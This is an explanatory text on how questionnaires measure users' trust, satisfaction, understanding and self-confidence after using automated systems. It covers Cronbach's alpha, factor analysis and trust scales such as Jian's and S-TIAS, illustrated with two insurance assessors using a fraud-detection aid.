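# Measuring trust, satisfaction, understanding and self-confidence after using an automated system

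## The four constructs and how a questionnaire measures them

An automated system is a machine or program that does part of a job a person could otherwise do. Examples include an aircraft's autopilot, the controller of a chemical plant, a car's lane-keeping function and a chatbot that drafts a report. Engineers can log how often such a system errs, but not what its users think of it, so researchers ask the users, usually with a questionnaire at the end of a session. Four questions recur: whether users trust the system, whether they are satisfied with it, whether they understand it, and how confident they are in their own ability to do the task.

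The answers do not always agree. Suppose two insurance assessors, Dana and Marek, each spend a morning with the same aid, which marks claims that look fraudulent and leaves the decision to the assessor. Afterwards, both rate the aid and then predict whether it would mark each of 20 claims they have not seen.

| | Dana | Marek |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | 5 | 5 |
| Satisfaction with the aid (1 to 7) | 3 | 6 |
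| Self-rated understanding of the aid (1 to 7) | 5 | 6 |
| Verdicts of the aid predicted correctly | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Confidence in judging claims without the aid (1 to 7) | 6 | 2 |

A designer who saw only their trust ratings would take Dana and Marek for the same kind of user. Dana knows the aid well and could do the work alone. She dislikes using it, perhaps because it is slow, and a designer can help her by fixing the interface. Marek enjoys the aid and thinks he understands it, but he predicts its verdicts little better than chance. He also doubts his own judgement, so he has little to fall back on when the aid is wrong. He needs practice on claims the aid gets wrong, and probably some practice without it. A faster interface would not help him with either problem.

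Trust and satisfaction are attitudes to the system. Trust concerns what the system will do for a person when something is at stake, and satisfaction concerns how well the system, or the experience of using it, met the person's needs and expectations. Understanding is knowledge of the system, which psychologists describe as a mental model, a person's internal picture of what the system does, how it does it and where it fails. Researchers can ask people how good they think that picture is (self-rated understanding) or test it, for instance by having them predict what the system will do in new cases (tested understanding). Self-confidence is a person's belief in their own ability to do the task without the automation.

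A small change of wording can change whose ability participants judge. At the end of the study in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants answered "How good do you think you are at planning events?" and then the same question about generative AI systems. They also rated how good they thought they were at working with generative AI, which is a separate ability that a person could easily rate high while rating their solo planning low.

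Published questionnaires do not always make it this clear what each item is about. The word "confident" often causes confusion. One of the three trust items in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of tools that help people judge whether an AI's answers are true, reads "I was confident in the AI tool", which does not measure self-confidence. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants rated their satisfaction with how they had used AI during the task, so someone who loved the tool could still give a low rating because they had used it badly. Another item in the same survey combined comfort and trust, so a low rating could reflect either. Satisfaction can also overlap with understanding. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a guide to evaluating systems that explain their own decisions, defines satisfaction with an explanation as the degree to which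 users feel they sufficiently understand the system. It warns that a person may feel satisfied with a piecemeal or flawed understanding, as Marek does.

### Trust and reliance

Most of this research follows Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, in defining trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The question of trust hardly arises without uncertainty or risk. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system or following its output.

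Lee and See defined trust as an attitude. The most widely used definition in research on organisations treats it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention, and some writers had identified trust with the risky act itself. To distinguish these definitions, Lee and See used a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs give rise to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour if circumstances allow. They chose attitude because workload, awareness of the situation and self-confidence also influence whether an operator switches the automation on, and a researcher who infers trust from the switching will mistake their effects for effects of trust. An operator may trust a controller and still lack the time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

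The opposite pattern, heavy use without much trust, appears in interviews about generative AI. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science graduate students who compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They used AI heavily, even though they thought it unreliable, because it was available late at night and they could use it in private. Eight volunteers describing their own habits cannot establish how common this is, and the team did not observe the students' reliance in their ordinary coursework. But the students' reasons are ordinary, and a trust questionnaire would not measure any of them.

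Relying on an aid can be right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people follow AI advice when it is correct and reject it when it is incorrect. They argue that neither trust ratings nor simple agreement with the AI reveals this. Accepting incorrect advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance. Suppose Marek accepts the aid's verdict on all 40 of the morning's claims, and the aid is right on 36. He gets 90 percent correct but catches none of the aid's four errors, so his record shows over-reliance and no under-reliance.

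Lee and See also named three grounds for trust. Performance is how reliable, predictable and capable the automation has been. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the person is using it for that. A trust rating of 5 can rest on any of these. Dana's might rest on process, because she has worked out what the aid looks for in a claim. Marek's might rest only on performance, if a run of verdicts seemed fine to him, or only on the aid's purpose, if he reasons that it presumably catches fraud because his employer bought it to do so. Trust with several grounds tends to be stable, but trust with a single ground can be volatile, so Marek might lose his after one morning of bad verdicts.

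The definition of process also ties trust to understanding. Lee and See expected operators to trust automation more if they could understand its algorithms and if those algorithms seemed capable of doing the job. The theory therefore predicts some correlation between trust ratings and understanding ratings, so a correlation does not necessarily mean the questionnaire is faulty.

A rating also doesn't measure whether the trust is deserved. Calibration is the match between trust and what the automation can do. A trust rating of 5 out of 7 may be too low for a very accurate aid and far too high for a poor one.

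### What "post-use" means

A post-use measure is a rating or test that a person completes after using a system, looking back on that use. It is easy to confuse with three related measures.

The closest in wording is a general disposition to trust machines, which a person carries from one system to the next. Disposition matters most at the start, when the person has little else to base trust on. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes a rapid shift during an interaction from trust based on disposition to trust based on experience with the system. Disposition also predicts behaviour poorly. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4 percent of the automation's failures in one condition, while low scorers detected 18.7 percent, although one would expect more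 complacent people to detect fewer.

Disposition and post-use trust are about different things, so subtracting one from the other does not measure change. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 participants averaged 3.57 on a trust scale about AI in general before the study and 3.85 on a similar scale about one chatbot after using it. The difference is statistically significant, but it may mean either that using the chatbot raised trust or that participants would have rated this chatbot above AI in general from the start.

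The second neighbouring concept is expectations before use. These are about the particular system but are based on description, reputation or guesswork. They influence what people report after use. In *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (2025), 45 people completed the same trust scale before and after trying a driving assistant, and the average rose from 50.70 to 59.97. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.61. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect linear relation in which both scores rise together.) Squaring 0.61 gives about 0.37, so people's scores before use predicted more than a third of the variation in their scores afterwards.

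Ratings taken during use track changes in trust. Kohn and colleagues point out that trust is fluid and that an occasional rating captures this badly. A rating taken after use reduces the whole session to one judgement, made when the respondent already knows the outcome. Past-tense wording can at least tie that judgement to the right session. The trust items in *To Believe or Not To Believe* are all in the past tense, such as "The AI tool was reliable". If the same item were in the present tense, a respondent may well answer about AI tools in general.

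### Items, scales and Cronbach's alpha

Nobody can observe trust directly. Stefana, Damiani and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, describe a construct as an attempt to measure real phenomena indirectly, through answers or behaviour. An item is a single question or statement, and a scale is a set of items scored together on the assumption that the same underlying quantity drives all the answers. A subscale is a part of a scale with its own score. Several items are better than one because the errors specific to each item partly cancel out when the researcher adds up the answers.

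Most items in this field use a Likert format, in which people mark how much they agree with a statement on a row of ordered points. Stefana and colleagues recommend five points when answers run from none to a lot, and seven when they run from one extreme to its opposite. An odd number of points leaves room for a neutral answer.

Some people agree with almost any statement. To detect this, questionnaire writers include reverse-worded items, for which agreement indicates a lower level of the construct, such as "I was wary of the aid" in a trust scale. On a seven-point scale, the researcher subtracts the answer from 8 before adding it to the total, so a 3 for wariness becomes a 5 for trust. But respondents misread reverse-worded items, especially those that just insert a "not", and these items are worse at distinguishing people with high and low levels of the construct. Stefana and colleagues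 advise using them sparingly.

Once the answers are in, researchers nearly always report Cronbach's alpha, a figure for how strongly the items of a scale agree with one another. *We Can Do Better*, a primer for beginners in scale development, explains it by way of halves. There are ten ways to split six items into two sets of three. For each split one can check how well the two halves agree, and alpha is the average over all the splits. In the standardized form that Alkhadim (2022), in *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items*, sets out, the formula is

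α = (k × r̄) / (1 + (k − 1) × r̄)

where k is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of items. Suppose Dana, Marek and a few hundred colleagues answer three trust items, and the three pairs of items correlate at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The average is 0.6, so alpha is 1.8 divided by 2.2, or 0.82. Three more items that correlate equally well would bring it to 3.6 divided by 4.0, or 0.90, although the items agree with one another no better than before.

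Textbooks give acceptable values of Cronbach's alpha from 0.70 to 0.95. Tavakol and Dennick (2011), in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, report a recommended maximum of 0.90, since a higher value suggests that some items repeat others in different words. They also stress that alpha describes the scores of a particular sample, so a value from one study does not apply to another.

### What a high alpha leaves open

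Alpha is evidence of reliability, the consistency with which an instrument measures. Validity is the extent to which it measures what its makers intend. A scale must be reliable to be valid, but reliability is not enough. For example, answers to three items about how pleasant the aid's screen looks would correlate strongly, but a scale made of those items would not measure trust, even if it were labelled "Trust".

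A high alpha also doesn't show that the items measure a single thing. The formula uses only the number of items and their average correlation, so a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even when the average correlation is low. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* repeats a demonstration by the psychologist Cortina, using a scale that mixes three unrelated dimensions. When items within each dimension correlate at 0.30, six items give an alpha of 0.28 and 18 items give 0.64. If the correlations within each dimension rise to 0.70, the 18 items reach 0.82, which many researchers would consider good, even though the dimensions are still unrelated. Near-duplicate items also raise alpha. Alkhadim's example is a pair of items about fear of upsetting "important others" and fear of upsetting parents, who are presumably among them.

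The misreading is still common. *Supporting Construction Worker Well-Being with a Multi-Agent Conversational AI System* (2025) used three items: whether the AI felt human-like, whether its answers were practical (a proxy for trust), and whether the user intended to adopt it. Alpha was 0.911 for the new system and 0.817 for the comparison system, and the researchers concluded that the items measured one coherent construct. These alphas show that people who rated one item highly tended to rate the others highly. A general liking for the system would produce that pattern, but so would three separate judgements that a good chatbot happens to earn together. Lee and See's chain also separates attitude from intention to use. *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* quotes the same inference from another field, where researchers took alphas of 0.90 to 0.92 as a sign that their instrument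 measured one construct.

Factor analysis can help show whether items measure one construct or several, which alpha cannot. It uses the correlations between all pairs of items to work out how few underlying quantities, called factors, could account for them. For example, a questionnaire might have three trust items and three satisfaction items about the claims aid. If the items within each group correlate at 0.7 and correlations across the groups are only 0.2, two factors fit. If all six items correlate at about 0.6, one factor is enough, even if the researcher labelled them as two constructs. Each item receives a loading on each factor, a number for how strongly the item is related to that factor. Exploratory factor analysis derives the grouping of items from the data, while confirmatory factor analysis checks how well the data fit a grouping the researcher stated beforehand.

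The method tends to divide trust itself into several factors. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) reports four related ones: affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. Affective trust correlated at 0.56 with competence trust and 0.59 with benevolence and integrity, but only 0.26 with perceived risk. Competence trust closely resembles Lee and See's performance, and benevolence and integrity resembles their purpose and process combined. Affective trust and perceived risk don't clearly fit any of Lee and See's three grounds.

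Factor analysis has weaknesses. Reverse-worded items can cluster because of their wording alone and look like a second factor, so a scale that measures only trust appears to measure both trust and distrust. The names of factors are the researcher's interpretation. The method also needs many respondents. Stefana and colleagues cite a grading in which 100 respondents is poor and 300 is good, though they allow that fewer than 150 can be enough when the items are strongly correlated. The chatbot and driving studies above had 60 and 45 participants, which is common for experiments but well below these numbers.

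With tests of understanding, it is unclear whether the items should agree at all. Marek may have noticed that the aid flags handwritten receipts without knowing that it also flags new customers. Edelsbrunner, Simonsmeier and Schneider (2025) argued that valid tests of knowledge in a particular domain will typically have low alphas for this kind of reason, and that a low alpha does not make them unreliable. Zitzmann and Orona (2026), in *When Cronbach's alpha does (not) indicate the reliability of domain-specific knowledge tests*, disagree. They point to a 12-item test of basic mechanics that covers four content areas but still behaves as a measure of one ability, with an alpha of 0.62. They concede that their general claim, that most knowledge tests work this way, is so far unconfirmed. People who know mechanics have usually taken a course in it, whereas someone who has spent a morning with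 an aid has learned only what came up, so scattered knowledge seems at least as likely there. For scattered knowledge, Zitzmann and Orona themselves recommend other evidence of reliability, such as giving the test twice and correlating the scores.

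## Questionnaires for trust

Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, reviewed 173 experiments on trust in machines and found 62 different questionnaires. In about a third of the experiments, the researchers had developed their own, often with questions from older ones. Few of the questionnaires had been checked thoroughly. Nobody had reported any evidence of reliability or validity for 24 percent of them, and for another 24 percent the only evidence was Cronbach's alpha.

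The most popular scale comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force that became a journal article in 2000. About 22 percent of the experiments used it. Researchers still disagree about whether its 12 items measure one attitude or two.

### Muir's ratings

An older set of ratings comes from Bonnie Muir, who studied how operators supervise simulated industrial plants. She started from research on couples by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, who argued in 1985 that trust between partners grows in stages. People first find a partner predictable, then dependable, and finally have faith in how the partner will act in situations the couple has not yet faced. Muir and Neville Moray applied these ideas to machines and extended them. According to Jian and colleagues, the resulting model treated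 trust as the sum of six components: predictability, dependability, faith, competence, responsibility and reliability.

Separate ratings are useful because a system can be high on one component of trust and low on another. A fraud aid that flags every handwritten receipt is predictable but not competent. An operator who gave it a single trust rating would have to weigh predictability against competence, and a researcher would not know how the operator had weighed them.

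Ratings of different aspects of trust often rise and fall together. In experiments in the 1990s, Lee and Moray used four items: predictability, dependability, faith and trust. Kohn and colleagues report that the answers on predictability and dependability mirrored the answers on trust, and suggest that this is why many later researchers asked only about trust. A single question is quick enough to ask during a task, but the same person's answers vary a lot when it is repeated, and they don't show why trust is low.

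### How Jian and colleagues turned words into statements

Jian and colleagues objected that earlier questionnaires reflected their makers' own theories. They first studied what people mean by trust, in three stages.

They first collected words by asking seven graduate students of linguistics or English to describe trust and distrust in writing and to judge whether each of 138 words was related to trust. They then dropped words that seemed irrelevant or ambiguous and added new ones from the descriptions, ending up with 96.

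Next, 120 people rated how closely each of the 96 words was related to trust or to distrust. Some rated the words for trust between people, some for trust in automated systems, and some for trust in general. The words people linked with trust were much the same in all three cases, which suggested that theories about trust between people could also apply to trust in machines. The team kept 30 words for the last stage, in which 30 more people rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs.

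A cluster analysis then sorted the words. This method joins the most similar words first and keeps joining words and groups until everything hangs on one tree. The researcher decides where to cut the tree, and each branch below the cut becomes a group. For trust in automated systems the team obtained 12 groups and wrote one statement for each:

| Words in the group | Statement |
|---|---|
| Deception, lie, falsity, betray, misleading, phony, cheat | The system is deceptive |
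| Sneaky, steal | The system behaves in an underhanded manner |
| Mistrust, suspicion, distrust | I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs |
| Beware | I am wary of the system |
| Cruel, harm | The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome |
| Assurance, confidence | I am confident in the system |
| Security | The system provides security |
| Honor, integrity | The system has integrity |
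| Fidelity, loyalty | The system is dependable |
| Honesty, promise, reliability, trustworthy, friendship, love | The system is reliable |
| Entrust | I can trust the system |
| Familiarity | I am familiar with the system |

Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). To get a single score, researchers reverse the scores on the first five items, which are negative, and average all 12.

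The table shows how much judgement went into a scale that Jian and colleagues called empirical. The ratings did not require them to turn the group with "love" and "friendship" into a statement about reliability. The last item is also a poor fit, since a person can distrust a system because they know it very well. No participant used an automated system at any stage. Jian and colleagues presented the scale as a proposal and asked others to test it on people who had used one.

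### Scales that start from a theory

Madsen and Gregor published their human-computer trust scale in the same year as the journal version of the Jian scale. Experienced computer users helped generate the factors, which the researchers then compared with existing theories. The scale has 25 items in five subscales: reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. Personal attachment, which is unusual in this field, covers whether people like using the system and would miss it.

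In 2017 Chancey and colleagues adapted this scale to Lee and See's three grounds for trust. They used the reliability items for performance, the understandability items for process and the faith items for purpose, and left out the other two subscales. The items match performance and process well but purpose less closely, because faith in a system's advice differs from a belief about why its designers built it. Still, the subscales can give different results. In one flight simulation, a harder steering task lowered ratings of performance and process but not of purpose.

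Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire, which researchers often use for automated driving, has 19 items in six subscales. Three subscales resemble the grounds for trust in Lee and See: reliability and competence, understanding and predictability, and the intentions of the developers. The others cover familiarity, a person's general propensity to trust automation, and trust in the system itself, which has only two items. Averaging all 19 items therefore mixes a person's judgement of one system with a disposition they had before using it. Razin and Feigh list a sample of 94 people for this scale, which is small for a factor analysis.

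The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) has nine items in two subscales. One measures how well people feel they understand the system, including what it can and cannot do, and the other measures how well they think it performs. Its makers surveyed 331 people. TOAST suits a tester who wants a short form, but its understanding subscale relies on people's ratings of their own understanding, which may be wrong.

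### Are trust and distrust opposites?

None of these theory-based scales has a separate subscale for distrust. The Jian scale has five negative items. Jian and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.95 between trust and distrust, and concluded that the two are opposite ends of a single dimension, so researchers could safely reverse-score the negative items.

Jian and colleagues calculated that correlation across the 96 words, comparing each word's average rating for trust with its average rating for distrust. Words that scored high on one scored low on the other. This is good evidence that English speakers treat "trust" and "distrust" as opposite in meaning, but it doesn't show whether someone who trusts a system a lot also distrusts it little. The study couldn't test that because different people rated the words for trust and for distrust.

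One person could have both attitudes. For example, Dana, the insurance assessor from the previous section, might trust the fraud aid on car accidents, where she has seen it do well, and distrust it on water damage, where it has misled her.

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of the question. The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their plans before collecting the data. The 1,485 participants, all US residents, each watched a video of an automated car and a video of a chatbot. For each participant, one system behaved well and the other badly. The bad car approached a crosswalk and did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian. The bad chatbot got basic facts wrong, such as saying that 50 is bigger than 5000. After each video, participants completed the Jian scale with "AI" in place of "system".

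The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis to compare two models. In one, a single factor explained all 12 items. In the other, the five negative items belonged to a distrust factor and the other seven to a trust factor. Three figures show how well each model reproduced the correlations in the data. RMSEA and SRMR measure error, so lower is better, while CFI has a maximum of 1 for a perfect fit.

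| | One factor | Two factors | Desired value |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | 0.157 | 0.103 | below 0.06 |
| SRMR | 0.085 | 0.051 | 0.08 or lower |
| CFI | 0.887 | 0.952 | 0.95 or higher |

The one-factor model missed the targets for all three fit measures. The two-factor model did much better but still missed the RMSEA target by a wide margin. An earlier version of the paper, *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), gives another reason for caution. It dropped the items on wariness and familiarity and fitted the two-factor model separately to the data for each of the four videos. The fit came close to the desired values only for the bad chatbot.

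The earlier version also reports a correlation of −0.67 between trust and distrust scores. Much of this comes from differences in quality between the systems in the videos, since a bad system lowers trust and raises distrust in almost everyone. The reported effect sizes imply that the correlation was only about −0.4 among people who watched systems of the same quality, which is much weaker than one would expect if trust and distrust were opposite ends of a single scale.

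These participants had only watched the systems. In *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) analysed 503 questionnaires from 91 people who had worked with an autonomous agent in military simulations, and also found two factors. Spain and colleagues (2008) found two factors with 60 students who had used an automated aid in a monitoring task, and *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version* reported two with samples of 310 and 508 adults.

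Wright and colleagues may have understated the separation between trust and distrust. Before the analysis, they removed questionnaires on which at least three of the five distrust answers were the same as at least four of the seven trust answers, because they considered such answers contradictory. Many of those respondents were probably careless, but if people can trust and distrust a system at the same time, this rule also removes some of the people who do.

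### The case for one general factor

Trust and distrust can form two factors and still share a common source. In the data of Wright and colleagues, the two factors correlated at 0.56 after the team reversed the distrust items, and at 0.69 when they kept one questionnaire per person. In that smaller set, the first factor extracted accounted for 68 percent of the variation in the answers and the second for 12 percent. A general attitude to the system, combined with a smaller difference between trust and distrust, would produce this pattern.

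A newer questionnaire about health advice from AI offers more support. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, the trust and distrust subscales correlated at −0.79. Trust correlated at 0.67 with a general survey of trust in automated systems, and distrust correlated with it at −0.66. These two correlations are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, so the distrust items added little for predicting that survey.

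Scharowski and colleagues also gave participants an eight-item trust scale from the guide *Measures for explainable AI*. A one-factor model fitted the responses fairly well, with an RMSEA of 0.073 and a CFI of 0.986. This fit is weaker evidence for a single factor than it looks, because only one of the eight items is negative and a single item cannot form a factor of its own.

### A real attitude or an effect of wording?

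The Jian scale has two factors, one made up of the negatively worded items and the other of the positively worded items. Razin and Feigh advise caution with any factor that is separated only by wording, because negative wording alone can produce a second factor. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that it has done so in questionnaires about usability and the look of websites.

They believe that trust is different, because there are theoretical reasons to separate it from distrust. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that trust lets people take risks calmly, whereas distrust is more emotional and prompts them to protect themselves. The correlations with feelings in Scharowski and colleagues appear to fit:

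| | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings | 0.40 | −0.14 |
| Negative feelings | −0.32 | 0.46 |

If distrust were the reverse of trust, the two correlations in each row would be equal in size and opposite in sign. They are not, especially for positive feelings. However, a habit of choosing high numbers would produce a similar pattern even if the rows were otherwise symmetrical. People with this habit score high on trust, distrust and both kinds of feeling, which pushes all four correlations upwards.

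The content of the distrust items is a better argument for a real difference. All but one are about deception, underhandedness, suspicious intent or harm, and none is a plain negation such as "The system is unreliable". A person can think a system unreliable without thinking it deceptive. The exception, "I am wary of the system", is negative but mentions neither bad intent nor harm. If wording alone created the distrust factor, this item should belong to it as clearly as the others. In the data of Scharowski and colleagues, it was related about equally to the trust and distrust factors, and *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports the same for 270 people who had read descriptions of AI systems. But among the people who had used an agent in the study by Wright and colleagues, it clearly belonged to the distrust factor.

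None of the studies above varied wording and content separately, which would be a direct test of which one explains the distrust factor. Researchers could do this by adding positive statements about honesty ("The system never tries to mislead me") and negative ones about performance ("The system often fails"). Content would explain the factor if the honesty statements grouped with the distrust items, and wording would explain it if all the negative statements grouped together. There is good evidence that the five items behave differently from the other seven, but much less evidence that they measure distrust in general. "Suspicion of bad intent or harm" may be a better name for what they measure.

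### One score or two

Scharowski and colleagues recommend averaging the trust and distrust items separately, without reversing any. For example, a new assessor who has barely seen the fraud aid might give low ratings throughout, averaging 2 for trust and 2 for distrust. Dana, who knows the aid well, might average 5 for trust and 6 for distrust because it is excellent on some claims and misleading on others. If the distrust items were reversed and combined with the trust items, the newcomer would score 3.67 and Dana 3.75. A researcher who saw only these scores would think the two had nearly the same attitude and would miss that the newcomer needs experience with the aid, while Dana needs a better aid for some of her claims.

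Separate scores for trust and distrust are less precise than a total score because each averages fewer items. Wright and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 20 people worked with an agent under four conditions. In one condition, participants had to fill in missing parts of the agent's reasoning. On the total score, trust was clearly lower in this condition than in the one before it. With separate scores, the drop in trust was only marginally significant, and distrust did not change reliably. With a sample this small, it makes sense to report the total as well.

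The same experiment weakly suggests that the two scores carry different information. Participants also rated how often the agent made errors, and these ratings correlated significantly with trust in all four conditions but with distrust in only one. However, with 20 people, a moderate correlation can easily fail to reach significance, so this is not strong evidence that distrust is unrelated to perceived errors.

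### Do the scales measure the same trust?

Razin and Feigh think that trust researchers agree more than their different terms suggest. They compared the items and factors of the better-validated questionnaires and sorted them into ten common factors, which research groups had often given different names. Faith in technology, for example, appeared in 10 of 25 reliable and validated questionnaires with several factors. In their view, all these questionnaires capture parts of one psychological model, in which some beliefs come before trust and others are closer to trust itself, though they concede that the boundary is not sharp.

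If that is right, people who score high on one trust scale should usually score high on another. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, tested this for the Jian and Chancey scales. They pooled data from four experiments in which 129 students flew a simple simulator while a 70 percent reliable alarm monitored the gauges. The students completed both scales more than once. A multilevel analysis separates differences between people from changes within the same person, while an ordinary factor analysis would mix the two.

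Both scales had the expected structure, with trust and distrust in the Jian scale and performance, process and purpose in the Chancey scale. But the two scales were only weakly related. The trust items of the Jian scale predicted all three Chancey subscales, with small to medium effects, while the distrust items predicted none. The choice of scale had also changed the results of individual experiments. In one, a harder steering task lowered trust on the Chancey scale but not on the Jian scale. In another, students who did three tasks at once reported more trust than students who did two, but only on the Jian scale.

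By contrast, Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the trust items of the Jian scale and the eight-item scale from *Measures for explainable AI*. There are two likely reasons for the difference. The eight-item scale is partly based on older questionnaires, including the Jian scale, so some of the agreement comes from shared content. Also, half of the videos showed a system that failed badly, which any trust scale should detect. The students in the simulator all had the same mediocre alarm, so the differences in their trust were subtler, and the content of the items matters more when measuring subtle differences. Researchers can therefore expect different scales to agree about whether a system is good or terrible, but not about which of two users trusts the same system more.

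### Positive bias and the order of the items

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues reported in 2019 that the Jian scale is biased towards positive ratings. One possible cause is that researchers reverse the scores on the distrust items and include them in the total. People hesitate to call a machine deceptive or underhanded, even when it works badly, and the reversal turns their low distrust ratings into high trust scores. As a rough estimate from the averages in Scharowski and colleagues, adding the reversed items to the trust items would raise the good chatbot's score from 4.57 to 5.04, the bad chatbot's from 2.00 to 2.50, and each car's by about 0.4.

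A shift of this size does little harm when a researcher compares two systems on the same scale, because both scores rise, but it can mislead someone who reads one score on its own. For example, a company might report that users trust its product because their average score is 4.3, above the midpoint of 4. Reverse-scored items could produce that average among people who don't find the product sinister but don't rely on it much either.

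The order of the items may also affect the answers, because all five distrust items come first on the original form. Someone who has just decided that a system is neither deceptive nor harmful may judge its reliability more generously. The questions about deception and harm could also make people more suspicious than they were before. The fixed order also makes it harder to settle whether trust and distrust are two separate factors. Because the negative items are next to one another, a change in mood or attention partway through the form would look like a difference between distrust and trust. Presenting the items in a random order removes this problem, but the effects of negative wording remain.

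### The three-item version

The Jian scale's twelve items are too many for a researcher who wants to track trust during a task. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* describes the Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS), which keeps three of them. Respondents rate how confident they are in the system, how reliable they find it and how much they can trust it.

The researchers used data from two studies of 270 people each to choose these items. Participants read about an AI application, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that recommends phone plans. In one study the application performed well or badly, and in the other it acted with or without integrity. The researchers favoured items that agreed closely with the rest of the scale and that predicted whether people intended to follow the system's recommendations.

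Two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, compared the short scale with the full one. The assistants differed in performance in one study and in integrity in the other, and both scales gave the better assistant higher scores. Trust scores on both scales also predicted intentions. In the performance study, an increase of one standard deviation in trust went with an increase in intention of 0.75 standard deviations when trust was measured on the short scale and 0.83 when it was measured on the full scale, with other predictors held constant. In the integrity study, the short scale predicted intentions slightly better than the full one.

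This is encouraging, but the researchers had picked the items partly because they predicted intentions, so the items were likely to predict them again. Participants only read descriptions and said what they would do. None of them used an assistant or followed its advice. The three items are also nearly interchangeable. Alpha was 0.97, which for three items requires an average correlation of about 0.92, so asking all three may add little to asking one.

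The short scale loses the ability to explain a score because it has no items on integrity, security, harm or distrust. It can detect a drop in trust after an assistant acts dishonestly, as it did in the last study, but a run of honest mistakes could produce the same drop. It also cannot distinguish newcomers who know too little to trust the aid from people who have learned to be suspicious of it.

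### Emotion and risk in a scale for generative AI

By contrast, the four-factor 2025 scale from *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, described in the previous section, adds affective trust and perceived risk to competence and good intentions.

Questionnaires have covered affective trust since at least 2000, when Madsen and Gregor asked about personal attachment. Chancey and colleagues dropped those items, and the Jian scale has none like them. This omission matters little for an alarm in a simulator. But chatbots converse with people and give them personal advice, so a scale that leaves out feelings could miss a large part of why people trust them.

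Perceived risk fits less easily into a trust score. In Lee and See's definition, uncertainty and vulnerability are features of the situation in which trust matters, not part of the attitude. In the study by Scharowski and colleagues, participants rated risk on a scale from 0 to 100, averaging 64 for the car videos and 27 for the chatbot videos, yet their trust in the two kinds of system was almost the same. Low perceived risk does not necessarily mean high trust, so it is better to report perceived risk as a separate score than to subtract it from a trust total.

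### Which scale suits which question

No scale is best for every purpose, and the choice should follow from what the researcher wants to find out.

| Question | Suitable scale | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Do people trust or suspect this system more than another? | Jian, with separate scores for trust and distrust | The distrust score may partly reflect wording |
| How does trust change during a task? | S-TIAS or a single item | Cannot explain a change |
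| What is people's trust based on? | Chancey | Items on faith stand in for purpose |
| How do users see an automated car and its developers? | Körber | Needs separate subscale scores, since some items measure disposition |
| Do users feel they know what a system can do, and does it perform well for them? | TOAST | Feeling informed is not the same as being informed |
| Are people emotionally attached to the system? | Madsen and Gregor, or the 2025 scale for generative AI | More items to answer |

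Dana and Marek both rated their trust in the fraud aid at 5. Their S-TIAS scores would probably be similar too. The Chancey scale could show whether Dana's trust rests on knowing how the aid works and Marek's rests only on a run of correct verdicts. If the designer worries that one of them secretly suspects the aid of working against honest customers, the distrust items of the Jian scale are the ones to use.

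## Questionnaires for satisfaction

Dana and Marek both rate their trust in the fraud aid at 5 out of 7, but Dana rates satisfaction at 3 and Marek rates it at 6. The meaning of that gap depends on how the satisfaction item is worded, because researchers use "satisfaction" for at least four things: comfort and a good attitude during use, the match between expectations and experience, liking, and contentment with an explanation.

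### What the word covers

Defining satisfaction by comfort and attitude comes from engineering standards. *Ergonomic requirements for office work with visual display terminals (VDTs)* (International Organization for Standardization, 1998) defined usability as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. It defined satisfaction as freedom from discomfort and a positive attitude to using the product. Its suggested measures included ratings of discomfort and liking, counts of positive and negative comments and, over longer periods, absenteeism and requests to move to another job.

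The next edition, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), added expectations to the definition of satisfaction. It defines satisfaction as the extent to which a user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet the user's needs and expectations. ISO confirmed this edition in 2023, so it is still current.

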